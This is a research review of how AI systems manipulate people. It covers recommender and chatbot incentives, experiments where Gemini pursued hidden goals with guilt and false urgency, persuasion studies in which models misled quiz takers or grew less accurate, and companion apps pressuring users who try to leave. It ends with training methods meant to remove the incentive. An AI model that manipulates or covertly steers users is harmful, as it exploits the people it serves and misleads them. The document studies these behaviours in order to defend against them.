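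- **A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning.** A language model writes its own greetings and gets a reward when someone returns.

Suppose each of the three methods sends Priya the message about her teacher. The app has no teacher, but each time she feels guilty and opens it. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition classifies the three messages the same way, because it is based on the output and its likely effect on the user. Klenk's indifference test also classifies them alike, because every method selected the message for its results, regardless of whether it gave Priya a reason to study.

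Under the 2020 study's 14 techniques, the click predictor would count as machine learning, and the chatbot as a combination of neural networks, natural language processing and reinforcement learning. The A/B test doesn't clearly belong to any of the 14, and many people wouldn't call it AI.

Manipulation seems to depend more on the artefact, at least if we group artefacts by what they do to people. All three systems choose a message for someone and learn from whether it worked. Dialoguers are an obvious place to look for manipulation, since the study's definition of them includes changing people's behaviour. The study's list of artefacts is less helpful for news feeds, which it groups with face recognition and medical diagnosis because they all turn an input into an estimate. But a feed also affects the people whose clicks it will learn from next.

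*AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative patterns in conversations with AI, also attributes them to several causes. A company may optimise a system for sales or engagement, or the patterns may arise unintentionally from training, personalisation or a developer's instructions to the model, which involve no training.

However, if many techniques can produce manipulation, we might expect a count to link it with many of them, so this explanation only works if researchers who write about manipulation often don't mention a technique. That is plausible, because someone studying how companion apps respond when users say goodbye doesn't need to know how developers trained them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that researchers sometimes discuss an issue without tying it to any technique or artefact. They also counted links between issues and artefacts, but they don't report in their text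 which artefacts were linked to manipulation, so we can't use it to check whether manipulation depends on the artefact.

### What the training method changes

The method still matters, because a system may have an incentive to manipulate people without acting on it. The language app illustrates three ways the method makes a difference.

One factor is how far ahead the method looks. If the guilt trip brings back more people on the first day but annoys many of them into deleting the app within three months, it would survive a one-day test but not a three-month one. In other cases, such as the news app, looking further ahead makes things worse.

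The methods also differ in how much they explore. The A/B test can send a guilt-tripping greeting only if somebody writes one. The click predictor chooses from 50 greetings, and if it always sends the one that looks best, it learns little about the others. The chatbot can vary its wording during training and produce a manipulative greeting that no employee would have written or approved.

The click predictor may not be safer than the chatbot, even though it only learns to predict the next click. The company also retrains it, adjusts its settings and keeps the versions that make the most money. Carroll and colleagues warn that this outer loop could favour slow forms of manipulation even if every round of training uses a short-term measure. Simulations by Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can have this kind of effect.

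There is also some evidence from language models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments from existing data on how people persuade one another, and found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. Their work draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory about how a speaker chooses what to reveal to a listener who updates their beliefs rationally. The result shows that the training method can affect how persuasive a model is, but it is weaker evidence about manipulation, because manipulation often depends on listeners being less than rational. Williams and colleagues, who produced manipulation in their experiments, attributed it more to the imperfect feedback than to the particular algorithm.

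These points are compatible with the idea that manipulation depends on the artefact. What a system does, and for whom, determines whether it has anyone to manipulate and what it might gain. The training method affects whether it learns to manipulate people. But even a complete count of papers by technique would not show the differences that matter here, because the 14 techniques are too broad. "Reinforcement learning" includes systems that look one step ahead and others that look a hundred steps ahead. "General machine learning" could include both a predictor trained once and one retrained every week.

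### A scattered field

There are few papers partly because researchers lack an agreed definition of manipulation and access to platforms' systems. Different fields also use the word for different things. In machine learning, "strategic manipulation" usually means people gaming a system, for example by changing what they put on a loan application because they know how the software scores it. In some older work on recommenders, manipulation means showing users inflated ratings. Financial regulators use the word for practices that distort markets. Interface designers study obstructive cancellation pages under the names "deceptive design" and "dark patterns", and others have studied persuasive technology since before modern chatbots existed. As Carroll and colleagues note, the legal rules on manipulation are spread over contract, consumer, competition and employment law, among other areas. A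 safety researcher who searches for "manipulation" will therefore find a lot of irrelevant work and miss some of the most relevant.

Secrecy makes it harder to tie manipulation to a particular technique. Outside researchers who study how a social media feed affects its users often can't tell exactly how the company trained it. Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm, but as of 2023 it had withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers that researchers would have needed to check it for manipulation.

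Safety research also tends to lag behind AI research as a whole. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared when various techniques and artefacts were most popular in each. Agents, for instance, became prominent in AI research in the late 1990s but peaked in safety papers in the early 2000s. Overall, the delay was about five years. This is a rough estimate from a few peaks, but if it held in the 2010s, safety papers from 2018 would mostly reflect systems popular around 2013. Personal assistants had become common by 2020, yet Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found them more often in media articles than in research papers.

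The small and uneven count is probably the main reason for the missing links, because it would have left gaps even if manipulation were not unusual. The count was small partly because of the state of the field. The argument from the greetings explains the missing links less well, but it is a reason not to read much into them, since a missing link to a technique tells us little about whether systems built with it manipulate people.

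### Does the finding still hold?

Later surveys show that manipulation is still a minor topic in how researchers classify AI risks, although these surveys share some of the same weaknesses.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review, which included papers found up to November 2023, sorted safety research into eight types of risk, none of which was manipulation. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. Work on training language models with human feedback came under "lack of control enforcement", along with other cases where a system's goals differ from what people want. The database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords, so it could have missed a paper on manipulative recommenders that used none of these words there, although the researchers also followed references from 11 influential papers.

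The same researchers did a much larger survey a year later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics up to July 2025, including work from major AI companies. They developed a list of 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety, and one of them read the title and abstract of each paper and assigned it up to three risks. Manipulation is not on either list. The closest risks had low counts:

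| Risk | Times assigned |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 |
| Over-anthropomorphism (treating AI as too human) | 16 |
| Emotional dependency on AI | 17 |
| Polarisation and echo chambers | 19 |
| Reward hacking and specification gaming | 97 |
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 |

Because the list had no category for manipulation, these counts would include any papers on it under other categories. For example, a paper on chatbots that flatter users for good ratings could reasonably count as reward hacking. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh based the lists on an analysis of the terms and topics in the papers, so manipulation would probably have had its own category if it had been a major topic.

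For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. Papers on the safety of generative AI rose from about 600 to more than 2,000 a year. Their list of topics includes addiction and other threats to people's minds, but not manipulation. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten concerned such threats. They found only two papers on addiction over the whole period, one about teaching a system when to suggest that users take a break. These numbers are approximate because there were too many papers to check the matches by hand.

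Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, though they say these rest heavily on their own perception. Companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers or that might put customers off, and have less reason to study whether people use their products too much. Academics often follow the industry's interests. It is also easier to find a violent sentence in one reply than a harm that develops over months of conversations. This last reason applies to only some manipulation, since a guilt trip can fit into a single message.

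The choice of conferences also affects such counts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Machine learning conferences accounted for 76.5% of them, and ethics and society conferences for only 2.5%. If every paper counts equally, the total therefore mostly reflects what machine learning researchers publish. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard saw similar trends when they looked separately at a leading conference on fairness and accountability.

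Neither they nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh repeated the 2020 comparison of issues and techniques, so we don't know how many techniques researchers now connect with manipulation. It may still be only a few, because so much recent work concerns language models. There are now enough studies of persuasion by language models to combine in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), and other researchers have measured manipulative patterns in different families of models. A keyword search for "manipulation" could miss much of this work, because its titles often refer to persuasion, sycophancy or dark patterns.

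A chatbot trained on human ratings combines neural networks, natural language processing and reinforcement learning, so a new map would probably show strong links between manipulation and these three techniques, and weak links to most of the other 11. Some of this concentration is now reasonable, because chatbots have a very large audience and researchers can test them without a company's permission, which they can rarely do with a social media feed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, among the subjects that need more research, so the recommenders that first made people worry about manipulation may now be getting too little attention.

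Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended that every safety paper state which issue, techniques and artefacts it covers and which it leaves out. For manipulation, it would also help to know what feedback the system learns from, how far ahead it optimizes, whether it tries new messages on users, and how its developer chooses between versions. Researchers can report these details for a model they train themselves, but for a commercial feed, usually only the company knows them.

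## How far can AI systems change what people believe and do?

A model can use manipulative tactics without changing what people believe or do. Researchers therefore distinguish how often a model uses such tactics (its *propensity*) from how often the tactics change people's beliefs or behaviour (its *efficacy*). Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both for the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

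### A chatbot with a hidden goal

In each country, one experiment was about public policy, one about personal finance and one about health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they said how strongly they supported a proposal, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a slower, gentler sleeping tablet and one that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy.

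The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

- **Cards.** Participants read short information cards that favoured one side.
- **Goal only** ("non-explicit steering"). Participants chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the risky fund. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Goal and tactics** ("explicit steering"). Gemini had a hidden goal, and its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

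The chats lasted at least five exchanges. The cards were one-sided too, so the results show how much more a chatbot influences people than a partisan leaflet does, but not how it compares with balanced advice.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who began on the opposite side counted as having changed their belief if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who already agreed, or was exactly neutral, counted as having a stronger belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

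They also measured two kinds of action. The first cost no money and involved signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second used the participant's bonus for taking part. People could donate some of it to a campaign group (the bonus was $3 in the US policy experiment), stake an extra $1 on the funds they had chosen, or give some up for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

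They report the results as odds ratios. In finance, 99 people who read cards came to hold their belief more strongly and 489 did not, so the odds were 99/489, or about 0.20. In the goal-and-tactics group the odds were 316/328, or about 0.96. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The share of people whose belief strengthened was 17% in the first group and 49% in the second, which is about three times as large, not nearly five times.

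Each cell in the table gives the odds ratio for goal only, then for goal and tactics, both compared with the cards. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1 (no difference).

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief | 1.39\* / 1.46\* | 3.53\* / 4.76\* | 0.73\* / 1.04 |
| Changed sides | 1.83\* / 2.10\* | 3.05\* / 3.44\* | 0.79 / 1.42\* |
| Action without money | 1.25\* / 1.34\* | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
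| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38\* / 1.52\* | 1.02 / 1.16 |

Gemini changed beliefs more than it changed what people did with their money. In finance, 52% of people who read cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 60% in the goal-only group and 62% in the goal-and-tactics group. In the policy experiments, about 12% of people who read cards donated, compared with about 15% of those who talked to Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance.

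Results from one subject may not hold for another. In the health experiment, Gemini given only a goal was *less* likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other experiments, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health. The health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive, so part of the difference between subjects comes from the cards.

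Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to act, but fewer of them came to hold their beliefs more strongly.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to count manipulative cues in the policy experiments. Gemini used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. A model may therefore use some manipulative tactics even when it is only told which side to argue for, though the judge was unreliable on borderline replies.

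The goal-and-tactics group saw more than three times as many replies with cues as the goal-only group, but on policy the two groups' results did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference to a few measures, such as how many people changed sides about a supplement. The goal-and-tactics figure is also at least as high as the goal-only figure in every cell of the table. Manipulative tactics may therefore add a small effect that the experiments mostly could not confirm.

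Counting cues is much cheaper for developers than recruiting thousands of people, and it would be a useful test before release if a high count reliably predicted a large effect.

Among the individual cues, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with *less* change in the direction of Gemini's goal, while maligning a group of people or casting doubt on the participant's sources of information was associated with more. These correlations are weak evidence, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests, and some would look significant by chance. They also do not establish causation, since Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

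The measure of efficacy also includes honest persuasion. Someone who chose the risky fund because Gemini explained it well counts the same as someone who chose it out of fear. In the goal-only chats about policy, more than nine in ten replies contained none of the cues, yet these chats changed more minds than the cards did. Much of the effect probably came from ordinary argument, or from people being more attentive in a conversation. Isolating the effect of manipulation would require another group whose chatbot argued for the same side openly and honestly.

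If manipulation is hidden influence, even a chat without any cues could count as manipulation, because Gemini's goal was secret. Participants in the goal-only policy group gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 when asked whether the chatbot had offered "a balanced and objective perspective", although it had instructions to argue for one side.

### Why chatbots persuade

Larger experiments on persuasion suggest that chatbots change political opinions mostly by supplying many claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasive setup moved opinion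 by 9.4 points.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.
- **Strategy.** Telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well than facts.

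The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive replies also made the small and large open models slightly less accurate, although nobody had rewarded them for false claims.

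The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and models that produce many claims quickly get more of them wrong. The cause may not matter much for safety, because a developer who optimises a chatbot for persuasion could still make it less truthful without intending to.

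AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) attributes chatbots' effect on voters to the number of claims they make, not to mastery of psychological manipulation. But David Rand, one of the researchers, points out in it that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot that makes twenty-five true claims for one side and none for the other is like a man who sends his friend accurate reports of plane crashes to keep the friend in town. People can allow for this if they know the chatbot is arguing a case, but not if they think it is giving neutral advice.

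The effect of conversation itself is less clear. In the 2025 experiments, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Elections are a harder test, because voters usually have firm views about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Brewminate reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Harris before the 2024 US election, while one supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters more than two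 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shifts averaged about ten points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for political advertising.

### Are chatbots better at this than people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders who had good reason to try hard. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

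The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the political topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. Professional canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with a tool built on the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

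The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. So its advantage came largely from producing more material, and may be smaller in speech, since people can talk much faster than they type. People were also poor at detecting false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

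Most of these experiments asked models to argue for a contested opinion, which makes it hard to say whether a person was worse off for agreeing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used quiz questions with checkable answers. In its main study, with 1,242 participants, some took a ten-question quiz alone. Others took it while chatting with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they had been assigned to argue for.

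| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

People without a persuader got 70% right. Claude was better than the paid human persuaders at both helping and misleading people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the main study, but it too was better at misleading people.

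Claude's advantage in how often people chose its assigned answer began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, apparently because they had learned to distrust it. They could learn this because they already knew some of the answers, but people often ask chatbots about things they can't check.

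### How long does it last?

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

The effects are much smaller after longer periods. In the study with debaters and canvassers, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation can have a small effect that lasts for months. None of these follow-ups tested how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

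### Opinions and actions

An AI system's effect on people's opinions doesn't reliably predict its effect on their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive chatbot for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

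The chatbots' effect on people's opinions was almost unrelated to their effect on signatures, with a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Giving facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The others included stirring emotions, making people anticipate regret and asking for small commitments before larger ones. All eight strategies increased signatures, and the differences between them were modest.

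This casts some doubt on the reassuring idea that chatbots persuade by informing people. Some of the strategies that worked better for changing behaviour are closer to pressure than to informing, although none is always manipulative. The petitions gained signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots may often have prompted people to act on their own views.

The AI had a similar immediate effect on charitable giving. In the comparison with canvassers, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on donations.

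### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. In their study, 3,160 American voters used a general-purpose assistant the researchers had built for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

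Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. At the end, other participants had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

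The hidden persuasion failed partly because it was rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a persuasive message was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark about basic income in an answer about household budgeting is much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to it.

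These users were also slightly more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to call their assistant biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a very small effect.

This is the best evidence so far about covert political persuasion by an assistant, but it doesn't rule out stronger effects. The instruction was deliberately restrained, the model had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. The result also depends on the goal. Basic income rarely comes up in conversation, but a system trained to keep people online or earn good ratings could pursue its goal in every conversation.

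### When users try to leave

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have a chance to manipulate the user at every goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and co-authors found emotional manipulation in 37% of the apps' replies to simulated goodbyes. Some replies included questions that pressured the user to answer, and others contained hints that the user would miss something by leaving.

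The researchers then tried these tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Most people who get an ordinary goodbye leave, so even this increase amounted to only a few more messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

The same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. A company that measures only how long users stay after saying goodbye would consider the tactics successful, and might not notice the harm until customers left. The study doesn't establish how the apps came to use these tactics.

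### Experiments on social media feeds

Field experiments on recommenders have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some users saw the newest posts first instead of the posts Meta's algorithm ranked highest.

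They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and unreliable content. Their political attitudes, including their feelings about the other party, did not change detectably.

This counts against the idea that feed ranking quickly makes people more extreme, but not against slower effects. Three months of a different feed might not undo years of influence, and the participants' friends still had the usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues also pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed may have been less harmful than usual.

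In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

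Ranking can therefore change how people feel about their opponents, at least for a short time. But in both experiments researchers chose how to change the ranking, and neither experiment tested whether a recommender had learned to alter its users because doing so raised its reward.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The chatbot experiments have a similar limitation, because a person nearly always chose the model's goal. They measure what a model can do when given a goal, but provide little evidence about how often an unprompted model would influence people for its own reward.

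The results of the election experiments are harder to apply to manipulation because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Under definitions that require manipulation to be hidden, this was not manipulation. The warning may have made people more resistant, so a covert attempt could work better. But payment kept them in a conversation that many would otherwise have avoided or left, and the study of basic income suggests that this matters a great deal.

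The stakes were also low, because it would be unethical to try to talk participants out of their savings or medical treatment. Researchers can ask people to risk a dollar on an invented fund, but few people have strong feelings about such a fund or mind losing a dollar. The same person might be far more careful with a pension, or easier to influence when frightened about a real illness, which an experiment with fictional sleeping tablets wouldn't reveal.

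Averages can hide harm to the people most at risk. If a tactic moved 2% of participants by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be one point. Williams and colleagues found that a model in simulated training could learn to target a minority of that size. The harm would barely show up in a large survey experiment that reported only averages.

Finally, talking to an unfamiliar chatbot for 10 or 15 minutes is different from talking for months to one that remembers the user's family, worries and past mistakes. Familiarity might increase the chatbot's influence, but it also gives the user more chances to catch it misleading them, as happened over only ten quiz questions. In the study of basic income, the effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.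 *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that the companies that run chatbots own much of the data on long relationships with them.

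## Can the incentive to manipulate be removed?

Penalising a system for manipulating people requires somebody to specify which changes in people are bad, in enough detail for a program to calculate the penalty. For political opinions, that would mean ranking opinions. Several research groups have therefore tried to change training so that systems have no incentive to influence people, whatever form the influence takes.

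### Moving learners between groups of users

Krueger and colleagues found in their experiments that an outer loop that copies successful learners can reward a learner for changing its future data. They designed *context swapping* to solve this problem. It trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to another copy after each step, so that a different learner benefits from the change.

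If 20 news recommenders rotate daily through 20 towns, a recommender that makes one town's readers more partisan today will be serving another town tomorrow, and another recommender will get the extra clicks. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that cooperates gives up half a point now for a whole point in the next round, but with swapping, that point goes to whichever learner arrives next. Defecting is then worth half a point more regardless of what the previous learner did, so the outer loop tends to replace the cooperators.

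The method assumes that the copies don't affect one another. It also needs more learners than steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares scores. In both of Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. It worked less well with small populations and very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

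Swapping did not work in the simulated news service. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that simulation in 2022, swapping slowed the recommenders' learning, so users' interests changed less at first. But the variety of users eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and because accurate recommendations change interests faster in this simulation, users' interests ended up drifting further than they did without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because learners keep returning to the same copies, and that the copies grow less alike over time. On a real platform, the copies would not even start out separate, because readers in different towns would send each other links.

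### Penalising changes in what people want

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed forecasting, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. Developers could then penalise changes that differ too much from those they have some reason to trust.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, but platforms have records of what they showed each user and what the user chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on such records:

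1. The network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. An assumed rule converts preferences into choices. Users mostly pick what they like best, with some randomness.
3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.

Researchers can forecast the effect of a new recommender by letting it choose items for a simulated user, predicting which one the user picks, adding that choice to the user's history and repeating the process.

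They also needed to estimate what users would have wanted without the system, so they ran the forecast with a recommender that picks items at random and called the result *natural preference shifts*. A random feed still influences people, but it doesn't steer them toward particular preferences. They used it as a substitute for observing people who could see everything available and had time to take it all in, since no such people exist.

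The penalised recommender then tries to maximise the total, over all steps *t*, of

*r*(*u*ₜ) + ν₁ *r*(*u*₀) + ν₂ *r*(*u*ₜ, natural).

Here *r*(*u*) is the value of the item the user picked, as judged by someone with preferences *u*. The three terms use the user's present preferences, original preferences and estimated natural preferences. The last two terms have weights ν₁ and ν₂, and in the experiment all three terms counted equally. Suppose a recommender turns a gardening enthusiast into a fan of celebrity feuds. Feud videos would score well on the first term but badly on the other two, so the recommender would gain little by creating the new taste.

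The table gives the results for simulated users. It compares recommenders that looked one step ahead with recommenders that used reinforcement learning (RL) to plan further.

| Recommender | Present preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
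| RL, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL produced the most engagement (the first column) and the lowest sum. It gathered users' preferences around one point where their choices were easier to predict. With the penalty, the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, and users' preferences stayed closer to the original and natural ones.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so the rise shows only that training can achieve the objective. Whether users are better off depends on whether the objective is a good one. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with unpenalised RL, which would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

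These figures come from what Carroll and colleagues call oracle training and evaluation, in which the recommenders practised on the simulated users themselves and the researchers calculated the scores from those users' true preferences. A real company would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. When the recommenders practised on the network instead, their true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the penalty still worked. The network also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender look much less harmful than it was.

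Real users are more complicated than these, and the method depends on a roughly correct rule for how people choose. The method can also penalise good influence. Someone who discovers opera through well-chosen recommendations would probably not have discovered it from a random feed, so the new taste counts against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

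### Ignoring the route that runs through the person

Farquhar and colleagues tried to remove the incentive without saying which preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both

- **subtle**, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and
- **manipulable**, meaning that deliberate attempts to change it can easily end badly.

A person's political beliefs are an example. A share price might be another, since the law may forbid a trader from deliberately moving it.

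A *path-specific objective* rewards a system for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part of the world. The designer first picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop under it. Training then scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

Write *a* for the action under consideration, *ā* for the default action, and *Z* for the delicate state. *Z*ₐ is the value *Z* would take after action *a*, and *Z*_*ā* is the value it would take after the default. Leaving aside chance and the system's later actions, ordinary training maximises the utility

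U(*a*, *Z*ₐ),

whereas a path-specific objective maximises

U(*a*, *Z*_*ā*) − U(*ā*, *Z*_*ā*).

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice. Since *Z* keeps its default value whatever the system does, the system can't gain anything by changing it.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, a system is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the shorter path by a river. The system has three actions:

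- **Go the long way.** The ice cream has mostly melted, so the reward is 1.
- **Go the short way.** The reward is 10 if the path is clear. If the person is there, nothing happens.
- **Barge.** This pushes the person into the river. It brings no reward in itself, but the system can then act again.

An ordinary system barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. Now treat the person's position as delicate, and let the default be that they stay where they are. The system has to evaluate each plan as if the person were still on the path:

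| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 |
| Short way | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then short way | 10 | 0 |

The system therefore goes the long way. A penalty of 11 for barging would have had the same result, since 10 − 11 is less than 1, but the designer would have had to anticipate barging. The path-specific objective only requires the designer to know that the person's position is delicate.

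If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the system takes the short way and collects the 10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the system can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. It would also have no incentive to pull the person out.

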